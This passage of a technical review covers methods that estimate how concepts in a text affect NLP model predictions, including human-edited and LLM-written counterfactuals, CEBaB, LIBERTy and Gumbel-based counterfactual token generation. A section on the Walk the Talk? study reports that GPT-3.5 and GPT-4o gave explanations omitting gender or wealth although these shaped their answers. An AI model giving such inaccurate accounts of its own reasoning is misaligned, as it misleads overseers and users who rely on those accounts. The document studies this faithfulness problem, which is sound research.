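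The researchers tried two ways of specifying the edit to the proxy. The input-based variant adds a symbol after the original review to represent a change such as "food becomes negative". The hidden-state variant gives each concept its own section of the internal representation, 192 numbers wide in BERT. To make the food negative, the researchers replace the food section with the one computed from any other review that is negative about the food. Because the replacement is the proxy's only source of information about the change, training forces the proxy to store the relevant information about food in that section.

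The researchers trained some proxies on 19,684 pairs written by crowdworkers, and others on 74,574 pairs that matched an ordinary review with a borrowed one, chosen by its labels as in Approx. The table gives the results for BERT, along with Gat and colleagues' average over ten borrowed reviews.

| Method | Pairs used in training | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result for each distance | None | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
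| S-Learner | Edited | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Approx, average of ten | None | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Proxy, input-based | Borrowed | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Proxy, input-based | Edited | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Proxy, hidden-state | Edited | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

With edited pairs, the proxies reduced the error by about 40% compared with the best earlier results, which came from three methods. The language model GPT-3, which rewrote the reviews after seeing a few examples, did almost as well.

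S-Learner hardly improved when it was also given the edited reviews. Wu and colleagues infer that the proxies do better because they train on the response to each edit, not just because they have more data. But S-Learner reduces every review to four labels, so it could hardly have used more data. The borrowed pairs are better evidence because they contain no edits, yet the proxy trained on them still beats every earlier result. Most of that gain may come from averaging out the peculiarities of individual reviews, since averaging ten borrowed reviews gets close to the same numbers.

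The larger improvement comes from the edited pairs, but it is less clear what it means, because the test pairs come from the same pool of workers, who followed the same instructions. If workers tend to hide a concept by deleting a clause, the proxy can learn how the explained model responds to deleted clauses. It would then score well even where the edits are poor counterfactuals.

A proxy can also replace the model it explains, since it predicts star ratings about equally well. The hidden-state proxy for BERT has an L2 distance of 0.45 when it explains BERT's predictions and 0.38 when it explains its own. Its separate sections also show which words influence each concept. In one review, "loud" counted most strongly against the restaurant through the noise section, while "friendly" and "waiter" counted in its favour through the service section. "Delicious" also contributed to service, wrongly.

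### Is an edited review a counterfactual?

A true counterfactual keeps all the background noise, which Gat and colleagues suggest includes a review's style, syntax and length. Edits often change these. Abraham and colleagues found that the share of characters that differed between each original and its edited version clustered around 28% and 77%, and a 77% change leaves little of the diner's own wording.

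Some edits also change more than the intended concept. One diner complained that a place was, at heart, "a HOTEL restaurant". A worker who had to make the review negative about noise changed this to "an extremely loud restaurant", and the rating fell from three stars to one. The edit also removed the remark about the hotel, so the noise may not account for the whole drop.

In another pair, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" is labeled negative about ambiance and has one star, while "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" is labeled as not mentioning ambiance and has five. CEBaB therefore records that removing a complaint about ambiance raised the rating by four stars, although the edit reversed the diner's whole opinion. Both pairs come from a random sample that Abraham and colleagues print, but its eight pairs are too few to estimate how common such cases are.

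An edit can also change too little. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) found that people who edit a text to change its label often leave some of the relevant features unchanged. If a review hints at bad food in two places and the worker changes only one, the measured effect of food is too small. The five labels might not reveal this, since the food can be labeled positive even if traces of the old opinion remain. The problem is probably worse in longer texts. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), workers who reversed the opinion of film reviews agreed less about which words to change in longer reviews.

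The value "unknown" raises a different difficulty, because a diner who has just eaten the food knows what it was like. Removing the lobster from the review changes only what the diner chose to mention, since the meal went the same way. The concept in CEBaB is therefore the opinion about food expressed in the text. This is adequate for explaining a model that receives only the text, but it fits less well with the instruction to imagine a different visit to the restaurant.

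The instruction to leave everything else alone also makes the measured effects direct. A terrible lobster might have made a diner less patient with the waiter, but an edit pair excludes such indirect effects by definition. Toker and colleagues criticise CEBaB for its simplicity, since its texts are short and its four concepts don't form chains in which one affects the next.

In 176 cases, two edits started from the same review and had the same goal, which gives some evidence of how much the result depends on the editor. In most of these cases, the two edits' majority ratings differed by at most one star, which Abraham and colleagues consider minor. But one star is about the average effect of changing service from negative to positive. A single edit is therefore a noisy measurement for anything except food, though averaging over hundreds of pairs removes much of the noise.

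The ICaCE error compares estimates with single edits, so this noise adds to the error of every method, and even a perfect explanation would not reach zero. To estimate how low the error can go, one could run BERT on both versions from each double edit and treat the effect measured with one as an estimate of the effect measured with the other. If the resulting L2 distance were near 0.45, the causal proxy models would already be about as good as a second human editor.

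## Counterfactuals written by a language model

In Wu and colleagues' tests, rewriting by GPT-3 did almost as well as the trained proxies. Gat and colleagues developed rewriting into an explanation method of its own. A language model rewrites a text with one concept changed, the explained model processes both versions, and the difference between its outputs is the estimated effect. The method doesn't need the explained model's weights. The same rewrites also work for every explained model, whereas a causal proxy model has to be trained separately for each one.

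### Which concepts the prompt holds fixed

The prompt's instructions come from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In the graph for the restaurant reviews, the circumstances of the visit influence the opinions about food, service, ambiance and noise, and all four opinions influence the text. The opinions about service and food are therefore correlated, and a rewrite that changes both would combine their effects. To isolate the effect of service, the prompt includes an instruction to keep the other three opinions unchanged.

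The star rating must not be held fixed, because all four concepts affect it. Among four-star reviews, those with worse service tend to have better food, so fixing the rating would create a correlation between service and food even if they were otherwise unrelated.

A counterfactual should hold a mediator fixed when estimating a direct effect and let it change when estimating a total effect. Gat and colleagues give the example of a patient who tells an online doctor about a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. A bad cough can cause a sore throat. For the direct effect of the cough, they told GPT-4 to make it weaker and keep the other two symptoms, and the throat stayed about as painful as before. For the total effect, they told it to keep only the loss of taste and mentioned that a cough could affect the throat, and the throat improved.

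Either text is a plausible counterfactual, since not every sore throat comes from coughing. But the total effect depends on how often the throat improves, and GPT-4's implicit estimate of what is likely determines that frequency in the rewrites. If a milder cough relieves the throat in 30% of patients but the throat improves in 80% of GPT-4's rewrites, the estimated effect will be wrong even if every rewrite reads well. Gat and colleagues leave this problem to future research and suggest weighting the rewrites by the correct probabilities. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) also uses model-written counterfactuals, to reduce bias. It assumes that language models have the necessary causal knowledge and acknowledges that its results depend on the assumed causal model.

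### Finding a text instead of writing one

ChatGPT took about four minutes to rewrite 100 reviews. Gat and colleagues therefore also developed a matching method, which searches existing texts for a substitute and handles 100 reviews in 0.27 seconds. A small language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the method picks the candidate whose embedding is most similar to the original's. Approx instead chooses at random among texts with the right labels.

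To train the embedding, the researchers collect four sets of texts for each review. For the lobster review with the rude waiter, and a change of service to positive, the sets contain texts like these:

| Set | Example |
|---|---|
| Counterfactuals by ChatGPT | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. |
| Real reviews with the right labels | A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service. |
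| Rewrites by ChatGPT that change the wrong concept | Excellent lobster and rude waiter. |
| Real reviews with the wrong labels | Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food. |

Training should make the embeddings of the first set most similar to the original's and those of the last set least similar. It compares the sets two at a time. With P for the set that should be closer and N for the other, it minimises

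loss = −log [ Σ_P exp(s/τ) ÷ (Σ_P exp(s/τ) + Σ_N exp(s/τ)) ],

where s is a text's cosine similarity to the original and τ is 0.1. Suppose each set contains one text. If the similarities are 0.8 for the text from P and 0.6 for the text from N, the loss is 0.13. If they are the other way round, it is 2.13. The full objective has six such terms, since four sets form six pairs.

This design makes little difference in ordinary use, where all the candidates are real reviews. Leaving out any of the sets changed the L2 distance by at most 0.02, and training without any of ChatGPT's texts worked about as well. The sets matter when the candidates include edited reviews. When the researchers added rewrites that changed the wrong concept to the candidates, the full method had an L2 distance of 0.70, compared with 0.83 for a version trained without such rewrites.

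### Results on the restaurant reviews

Gat and colleagues compared the methods on CEBaB, the benchmark of reviews edited by people. They explained five models: DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and two sizes of Llama 2. Each error in the table is an average over these models and the benchmark's three distances.

| Method | One rewrite or match | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
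| Rewriting by ChatGPT, with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Rewriting by ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Learned matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Approx | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching with an untrained sentence embedding | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Random review | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting has about half the error of Approx. For BERT, ChatGPT with three examples reached an L2 distance of 0.45, the same as the best causal proxy models, although it needed only 12 human edits in total. T5, a much smaller model, did slightly better, but like the proxies, it was trained on edits by the same pool of workers who wrote the test pairs.

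Among the matching methods, averaging several matches helps about as much as choosing a better match. Averaging ten random reviews gives a lower error than using one review chosen by Approx, and averaging ten chosen by Approx gives a lower error than using one chosen by the learned embedding. Averaging too many matches increases the error, because later matches resemble the original less. For DistilBERT, the learned method did best with about 20 matches, and with 100 it did no better than with one.

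Averaging ten of ChatGPT's rewrites reduces the error only from 0.30 to 0.28. If the errors of the ten rewrites were unrelated, they would mostly cancel. Much of the remaining error must therefore be common to all ten or come from the single human edit used as the reference.

Toker and colleagues argue that the error is also low because people and language models both make the smallest edit that changes the concept. On this view, CEBaB measures how well a model imitates human editors. Rewriting does much worse on Toker and colleagues' own benchmark, where the reference texts come from an explicit causal model.

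### Order-faithfulness

Someone who checks a hiring model may not need exact effect sizes, but does need to know whether gender matters more than experience. Gat and colleagues call a method order-faithful if it ranks effects correctly. Let C₁ and C₂ stand for two changes, such as making an applicant female or adding five years of experience, and let S be the method's estimate. The method is order-faithful if, for every such pair,

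E[S(C₁)] > E[S(C₂)] exactly when CaCE(C₁) > CaCE(C₂),

where E is the average over datasets from the same data-generating process. An order-faithful method can still get the order wrong on a single small dataset. The definition also takes the sign into account, so a change that lowers the score by 0.5 ranks below one that raises it by 0.01.

Gat and colleagues prove that methods using approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful for every data-generating process. They also prove that for any non-causal method, there is a case where it gets the order wrong.

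The proof of the first part is short because the definition does most of the work. A text is an approximate counterfactual if

f(text) = f(true counterfactual) + ε, with E[ε] = 0.

If the rewrites have the correct effect on average, the errors ε average out, so the expected estimate equals the CaCE and the order must be right. It is uncertain whether a language model's rewrites meet this condition, and the theorem gives no reason to believe that ChatGPT's do.

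Even a small side effect of the rewriting can change how concepts rank. Suppose a language model tidies the prose of every job application it rewrites, and the hiring model scores tidier applications 0.05 higher. Rewriting a man's application as a woman's then adds 0.05 to the estimated effect of being a woman, and rewriting a woman's as a man's subtracts 0.05. If 80% of the applicants are men, the average error is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.03. A true effect of 0.02 would then be estimated as 0.05, and gender would wrongly rank above a concept whose effect is correctly estimated as 0.04.

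For the second part, a non-causal method is any calculation from existing texts, the explained model's outputs for them and the labels of the concept in question. Gat and colleagues start from a case in which C₁ has the larger effect. They add a hidden concept C₀ that is 0 in the existing data whenever the first concept has its old value c₁, and never otherwise. They also replace the explained model f with

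f′ = f + 2d·[first concept = c₁] − 2d·[C₀ = 0],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not, and d is the difference between the two original effects. In the existing data the additions cancel. The new model therefore gives the same outputs as the old one, and the non-causal method gives the same ranking. But intervening on the first concept leaves C₀ unchanged, so the effect of C₁ is now 2d smaller and falls below that of C₂. (The published formula has the plus and minus signs the other way round, which would make the effect larger instead.)

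The construction is artificial, since f′ responds to C₀ even if the text contains no trace of it. It shows that non-causal methods have no guarantee, but it does not show that they usually fail. It also applies to matching, which Gat and colleagues class as an approximate counterfactual method. Matching relies on existing texts and the model's outputs for them, so it would give the same estimates for f and f′, and some of those estimates would be wrong. In the altered case, its matches are no longer approximate counterfactuals. So whether a method satisfies the definition also depends on the data and the model.

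Rewriting has an advantage that the theorem doesn't account for. Running the explained model on new texts can expose behaviour that existing texts never trigger. Goyal and colleagues did the same for images by recolouring the bars.

### When GPT-4 writes the reference texts

Gat and colleagues built a second benchmark without human editors. It contains 4,000 tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism and Hillary Clinton, which people had already labelled as supporting, opposing or neutral. The concepts are the writer's age, gender and job. For 70% of the tweets, the researchers assigned values to two of these concepts and had GPT-4 rewrite the tweet to match. They made some combinations more common than others so that the concepts correlated with the original labels. For each of the 500 test tweets, GPT-4 then wrote six counterfactuals, which provide the reference effects.

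ChatGPT wrote the rewrites for the explanation method under test. The matching methods could only use tweets about other subjects, which made their task harder. The table gives the results for a classifier trained on the original labels, with one rewrite or match per tweet.

| Method | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by ChatGPT | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Learned matching | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
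| Approx | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Random tweet | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Rewriting does best on all three distances, but its cosine distance is only slightly better than a random tweet's. On the restaurant reviews, ChatGPT's cosine distance without examples was between 0.26 and 0.35. Many of the reference effects for tweets are probably close to zero, and the direction of such a small effect is mostly noise.

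The bigger problem is circularity, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 come from the same company and probably learned from much of the same text. If both make a writer sound like a farmer by using the same clichés, the estimate will match the reference even if farmers don't tweet like that. Gat and colleagues briefly caution readers about this comparison because a model wrote the references. Goyal and colleagues' test with blond hair had a similar weakness, because an image generator produced its reference.

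In one of the benchmark's examples, GPT-4 had to rewrite a teenage girl's complaint about harassment so that the speaker was a farmer. It placed the incident "out in the field", but also replaced "OMG, like" with "Gosh", which removes a sign of her age. If ChatGPT makes the same mistake, the benchmark will count it as correct. Having people write some of the references would show how much of the two models' agreement comes from shared errors like this one.

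### Testing a model's own explanations

Language models can also explain their answers in words. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) used rewriting to test whether these explanations name the concepts that affected the answer. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders, the model preferred the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills and age but never gender.

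The researchers measure two quantities for each concept in a question. The causal effect (CE) compares the probabilities of the answers y before and after a rewrite:

CE = average over rewrites x′ of Σ P(y | x′) · log [P(y | x′) ÷ P(y | x)],

where x is the original question and the sum runs over the possible answers. It is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they diverge. The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in a question. The effects are direct, since each rewrite is supposed to change only one concept.

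GPT-4o identified the concepts and wrote the counterfactuals, either by removing a concept or by swapping it between the two people in the question. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all since superseded, then answered every version 50 times.

Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of the probabilities, so Matton and colleagues pool information across questions with a Bayesian hierarchical model. Each rewrite has a coefficient β for how much it changes the log-odds of an answer, with the prior

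β ~ N(0, σ_K),

where K is the concept's category, such as identity or behaviour. If identity concepts strongly affect several questions, the estimated σ for identity is large, and the model readily accepts strong effects in other questions. If they rarely matter, σ is small and the model pulls noisy estimates towards zero. The prior is centred on zero because the same concept can favour different answers in different questions. A second hierarchical model pools the correlations in the same way, as many questions contain only a few concepts.

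The table gives the average faithfulness for 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three, has the highest score on both sets, but the intervals overlap too much for the ranking to be reliable. The text clearly answers five of the social-bias questions, such as who stayed in the car, and all three models scored 0.95 on these. This is a useful check, because one would expect honest explanations when the answer is clear.

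The individual questions are more informative than the averages. In one, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, and the question is which man is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always declined to choose and cited the men's ambiguous behaviour. When the rewrite left out their wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help. Its explanations never mentioned wealth, which had an effect of 0.64, but always mentioned the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training taught the model to avoid judgements about social groups, and that its explanations don't reveal this.

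The faithfulness score can mislead because it is a correlation, which ignores the size of the effects. In a question about two office workers, the three concepts had effects of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.03 on GPT-4o, so none mattered much. GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the workers were doing, but it still scored 0.80 for faithfulness.

The rewrites also contain mistakes. *Walk the Talk?* reports errors in 6% of the sampled social-bias rewrites and 10% of the sampled medical ones. Some of the faulty rewrites changed a concept in only part of the question, and others also changed a second concept.

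A correct rewrite can also fail to remove a concept. One medical question describes a patient with anorexia who calls herself fat and refuses meals. Removing the word "anorexic" changed the models' answers very little, although their explanations always cited her eating disorder. The models could probably still infer the disorder from the rest of the text. If so, the explanations may have been right and the measured effect too small. *Walk the Talk?* proposes removing several related concepts together, and notes that replacing a concept's value is less prone to this problem than removing it.

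Later prompts are stricter. For the same kind of social-bias questions, *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) tells the rewriter to edit only the clauses that state the concept and to copy the answer choices word for word. This should reduce accidental changes, but clues to the concept elsewhere in the question will remain.

### Correcting for side effects

Even a perfect edit changes the wording, and a model may react to that alone. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. EQUITRIAGE had found a similar result with patients' names.

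Yang and colleagues therefore propose comparing every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. When they applied this to an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The comparison can still detect real effects, since it found a clear gender bias in a model that infers people's occupations from their biographies. But a non-significant result doesn't prove that gender has no effect, because changing the gender and paraphrasing could alter the same number of answers for different patients and different reasons.

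Matton and colleagues did not use such a baseline. Their CE can't be negative, so sensitivity to wording can only increase it. Many of their medical effects are between 0.01 and 0.05, and rewording alone might account for some of them.

When effects have a sign, it is possible to cancel a side effect instead of only measuring it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, do this for reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during training. They rewrite each response twice, first to change the concept and then to change it back. For a response y that has the concept, with y₀ for the first rewrite and y₁ for the second, the estimated effect is

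R(y₁) − R(y₀) instead of R(y) − R(y₀),

where R is the reward. Both texts in the new comparison have been through the rewriter, so a change it always makes affects both scores equally. Goyal and colleagues' decoder-only estimate probably has the same advantage.

To test the method, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that begin with a vowel. The first letter should have almost no effect on the reward. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the typos without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite made it begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite (the single-rewrite estimate) would imply that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2.0 points, while comparing the two rewrites (the double-rewrite estimate) gives the expected 0. Across the dataset,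 the error of the single-rewrite estimate grew as the researchers added more typos, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the change, and their effect on the reward must add to the concept's effect without interacting with it. The first assumption would often fail for restaurant reviews. If a review mentions lobster, removing the food deletes that detail, and a second rewrite that restores a positive opinion about food starts from a text that no longer contains it. The method also suits average effects better than individual ones, because neither of the texts it compares is the original.

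The correction can change conclusions about real models. Reward models are reputed to favour long responses, but for several leading ones the double rewrite gave a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of averages did. The true effects in these models are unknown, so Reber and colleagues checked a related case indirectly. They varied how strongly helpfulness and complexity were correlated in a set of responses but kept the reward model the same, so the estimated effect should not have changed. The double-rewrite estimate stayed the same, while the estimate from the plain comparison changed a great deal.

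## Texts generated from an explicit causal model

LIBERTy, a benchmark by Toker and colleagues, has three datasets: CVs, patients' posts on a medical forum, and interviews with nurses about their jobs. The researchers generated these texts from equations they wrote and recorded the random choices behind each one, so they can change one concept and repeat the process with the same random choices. A language model that rewrites a finished text has to guess how the text came about. For example, a CV doesn't show which degree the applicant would have taken had she been a man.

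### From concepts to a text

Each dataset has its own SCM with eight or nine variables, one of which is the label that the explained model predicts. The label is the applicant's quality for CVs, the disease for forum posts, and whether the nurse experiences no violence, verbal violence or physical violence at work for interviews. The interview graph comes from an epidemiological study in Minnesota. The other two draw more loosely on medical studies and US labour statistics.

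A pair of CVs comes about in five steps:

1. A program draws the noise terms and computes the concepts in causal order, starting with gender, race and age.
2. It draws a persona and a template. The persona gives the applicant an occupation, a reason for choosing it, a skill and a family anecdote. The template is an outline based on a real personal statement.
3. GPT-4o writes the CV from the concept values, the persona and the template. It does so at temperature zero, a setting at which a language model always picks the most probable next word.
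4. The program changes one concept and recomputes all the concepts downstream of it, using the recorded noise.
5. GPT-4o writes a second CV from the new values, with the same persona and template.

The last two steps are Pearl's action and prediction. Abduction requires no inference because the noise is already recorded. GPT-4o never receives the causal graph, and in the printed examples its instructions don't include the label either.

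Without a persona and a template, all applicants with the same concept values should get the same CV, because the temperature is set to zero. Toker and colleagues also found texts generated without them generic and repetitive. They therefore had another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, turn 342 personal statements into 1,235 templates and invent 990 personas. Together these allow about 1.2 million different CVs for each combination of concept values. The forum posts use templates abstracted from 1,310 Reddit posts. The interviews follow scripts that combine one of ten phrasings for each question with an opening and a closing sentence.

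### One applicant as a woman and as a man

The CV dataset codes every concept as a whole number. Gender G is 0 for women and 1 for men. Race R runs from 0 to 3 (Black, Hispanic, White, Asian) and age group A from 0 to 2. The equations for the other variables are

E = round(0.4·(R + A + G) + U₁)

S = round(0.45·E + 0.25·A + U₂)

W = round(0.5·A + 0.3·E + U₃)

V = round(0.2·E + 0.3·S + U₄)

C = round(0.15·(E + W) + U₅)

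Q = round(0.3·(E + V + C + W) + U₆)

where E is education, S socioeconomic status, W work experience, V volunteering, C certificates and Q quality. Each U is a noise term drawn from a bell curve. If a result falls outside a variable's range, the program replaces it with the nearest permitted value.

One example is a Hispanic woman aged between 33 and 44, so R = 1, A = 1 and G = 0. The table shows the calculation of her CV and of the CV she would have had as a man, with the same noise.

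| Variable | Noise | As a woman | As a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.35 | 1.15 → 1 (bachelor's) | 1.55 → 2 (master's) |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.25 | 0.95 → 1 (medium) | 1.40 → 1 (medium) |
| Work experience | 0 | 0.80 → 1 (6–10 years) | 1.10 → 1 (6–10 years) |
| Volunteering | −0.35 | 0.15 → 0 (no) | 0.35 → 0 (no) |
| Certificates | 0 | 0.30 → 0 (no) | 0.45 → 0 (no) |
| Quality | −0.15 | 0.45 → 0 (not recommended) | 0.75 → 1 (potential hire) |

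GPT-4o's new instructions differ from the old ones only in that the applicant is now a man and has a master's degree. The label also improves, but it isn't included in the instructions.

An editor who changed only the gender would produce a man with a bachelor's degree. His label would still be "not recommended", because gender is not in the equation for quality and affects it only through education. Suppose a hiring model does not use gender and scores this applicant 0.3 with a bachelor's degree and 0.5 with a master's. The direct effect of gender on the score is 0, and the total effect, which LIBERTy measures, is 0.2.

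Changing an applicant from female to male does not always change the degree. If the education noise were 0 instead of 0.35, the two sums would be 0.8 and 1.2, which both round to a bachelor's degree. Among applicants of this race and age, this change raises the degree in about 40% of cases. The equations in LIBERTy determine such frequencies, whereas Gat and colleagues could not tell GPT-4 how often a milder cough should also relieve a sore throat.

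The equations are invented, and race is coded as a number from 0 to 3 for convenience. Toker and colleagues argue that this does no harm, because faithfulness concerns only the model being explained. But total effects also depend on the equations, as in the example of the flats, so a method's score could differ under other coefficients.

### A symptom that changes the diagnosis but not the disease

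In the forum posts the causal order is reversed. The program first draws the disease (migraine, sinusitis or influenza, each with a probability of one third), and the disease then influences seven symptoms, each of which is absent, mild or strong. For dizziness the equation is

D = round(0.9·M + U),

where M is 1 for migraine and 0 for the other two diseases. A migraine patient with U = 0.2 gets 1.1, which rounds to mild dizziness. Setting D to 0 removes the dizziness from the post, but the patient still has a migraine because no arrow leads from dizziness to the disease. The effect of every symptom on the true label is therefore exactly zero.

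A classifier has to infer the disease from the symptoms, so changing a symptom does change its output. Toker and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a medium-sized language model, on the posts. They then added up the absolute changes in its three class probabilities, which can total at most 2. The average total was 0.51 for changing dizziness and 0.69 for changing sensitivity to light.

Sensitivity to light also has an indirect effect, since each level of it adds 0.3 to the sum that determines the headache. If a patient is very sensitive to light, removing that symptom lowers the sum by 0.6, which is often enough to make the headache milder. The 0.69 includes the effect of these milder headaches on the classifier's output. Dizziness affects no other symptom, so its total and direct effects are the same.

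### How well the texts convey the concepts

For each test text, Toker and colleagues chose three concept changes at random. Each dataset also has 1,500 texts for the explained model and 500 for training the explanation methods, none of which come with counterfactuals. Thirteen people rated samples of the texts, with these results:

| Dataset | Pairs | Average words per text | Concept values conveyed | Plausibility of the counterfactual (1–5) |
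|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with nurses | 1,317 | 351 | 97.9% | 4.63 |
| Forum posts | 932 | 311 | 100% | 4.62 |
| CVs | 998 | 313 | 84.7% | 4.07 |

On average across the datasets, the raters judged that 94.2% of the concept values were stated in the text or could be inferred from it. They rated the texts 4.85 out of 5 for fluency and 4.79 for coherence.

The CVs are noticeably worse. Each has eight concept values, so a rate of 84.7% means about 1.2 of them are missing or wrong in an average CV. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filters socially sensitive information. The templates may also contribute. They were supposed to contain nothing about the concepts, but the one printed template includes an instruction to present volunteering experiences, and volunteering is one of the concepts. The CV of an applicant who has never volunteered might then include volunteering experience,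 which the raters had to count as an error.

The reference effect is still correct when a generated text omits a concept's value. If GPT-4o leaves race out of a CV, for example, the explained model can't react to race in that CV, and the measured effect reflects this. But the benchmark then tests explanation methods on weaker signals of race than the equations suggest, and perhaps weaker than those in real CVs.

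For the plausibility score, raters judged whether the second text could come from the same person in a world where the concept was different. The high average of 4.44 suggests that the pairs are believable, but it is weak evidence that there were no accidental changes, because a believable second text can still differ from the first in ways unrelated to the concept.

### What else changed in three printed pairs

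Toker and colleagues print one pair from each dataset. In the pair of CVs, the socioeconomic status of a woman in digital marketing changes from low to medium, and every other listed concept stays the same. The first CV says she succeeded despite her background. The second attributes her work ethic to her "medium socioeconomic background". It also says she has led teams and made clients' brands more visible, neither of which the first CV mentions. A hiring model that rewards leadership would score the second CV higher, and the benchmark would record the difference as an effect of socioeconomic status.

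In the pair of interviews, a male nurse becomes female. The equation for the department adds 0.5 for men, and without that 0.5 the result falls from 2 (psychiatry) to 1 (intensive care). The changes in gender and department each lower the risk of violence by 0.5 in the equations, so the label most likely falls from physical to verbal violence. These differences are intended, but the interviews also differ in other ways. The man has a name, James, and the woman has none. James says he trained as a registered nurse before becoming a licensed practical nurse, while the woman says she trained as a practical nurse from the start. The type of licence is a concept and should be the same in both interviews. GPT-4o also asked some questions in a different order, although both interviews are supposed to follow the same script.

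The second forum post in the pair is meant to describe the same patient without her slight weakness. It omits the sentence about feeling tired but adds one saying that she struggles to keep up with the energy of her niece and nephew. A classifier could read this as a sign of weakness, and then the measured effect of removing the symptom would be too small.

Three pairs are too few to show how common such differences are, but the differences are not surprising. GPT-4o writes the second text from scratch, and one different word early on can change the rest of the text. It also receives the same persona for both texts but may use it differently, because its instructions allow it to adapt the persona where the persona conflicts with the concepts. It often has to, since the printed persona of a nurse refers to the nurse as "she", which is wrong whenever the nurse is a man.

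The pairs are still technically exact counterfactuals. GPT-4o is part of the data-generating process, and its instructions for the two CVs differed only in socioeconomic status, so that difference caused the remark about leading teams. But a chance remark about leadership is noise to a reader who wants to know how a hiring model treats poorer applicants. Toker and colleagues call their references "silver" rather than gold because the process and the texts are synthetic.

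As with the human edits in CEBaB, averaging reduces this noise in the CaCE but not in the single ICaCEs that LIBERTy uses to score explanations of individual texts. Averaging also would not remove a systematic habit, such as a tendency of GPT-4o to give better-off applicants more achievements. One could estimate the size of the chance differences by having GPT-4o write the text again from the same concept values, listed in another order, and measuring how much the explained model's output changes. Yang and colleagues' paraphrases serve the same purpose for edited texts.

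### Why the writer must not choose words at random

Chatbots normally run at a temperature above zero, which means that the language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then draws one at random. If GPT-4o had written the CVs this way, it would have made new random draws for the second CV. The noise would then have differed between the two worlds, whereas the definition of a counterfactual requires it to stay the same. Toker and colleagues report that random drawing often produces an entirely different story, even if the instructions differ in only one concept.

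The average effect could still be estimated despite random variation in how the texts are generated, because that variation cancels out over many texts, but estimates of individual effects would be distorted. Averaging the explained model's outputs over many counterfactuals for the same applicant would not fully solve this, because the original CV would still come from one particular set of random draws.

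Even at temperature zero, hosted models such as GPT-4o sometimes return slightly different texts for identical requests, for technical reasons the user can't control. Generating some of the original texts a second time would show how often this happens.

The alternative is to allow random draws but record them, like any other noise. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a model that names blue as its favourite colour and adds that it is the colour of the sea. They replace "blue" with "purple" and let the model continue. It thanks the user for asking when the draws are new, but when the recorded draws are reused, it says that purple is the colour of lavender, which keeps the structure of the original answer and changes only the content to fit the new colour.

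Chatzi and colleagues store the random number generator's state for every position in the text. Reusing only the seed is not enough, because the generator would then restart from its first number when the model continues from the middle of a sentence. That number was originally used to generate the first word of the answer.

### Three words and their noise

To reuse a random draw after the probabilities have changed, one needs a rule that turns probabilities and noise into a word. Chatzi and colleagues use the Gumbel-max rule. Every candidate word w gets the score

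log p(w) + U(w),

where p(w) is its probability and U(w) is a noise term from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The word with the highest score wins. With this particular distribution, each word wins exactly as often as its probability says it should.

Suppose the model is choosing among three words to complete the sentence "My colleagues would call me …" in a CV. Changing the applicant's work experience from short to long changes the probabilities of the three words, while the noise stays the same.

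| Word | Noise | Probability (short experience) | Score | Probability (long experience) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ambitious | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.02 | 0.3 | −0.30 |
| funny | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.62 | 0.2 | −1.31 |
| patient | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.01 | 0.5 | −0.09 |

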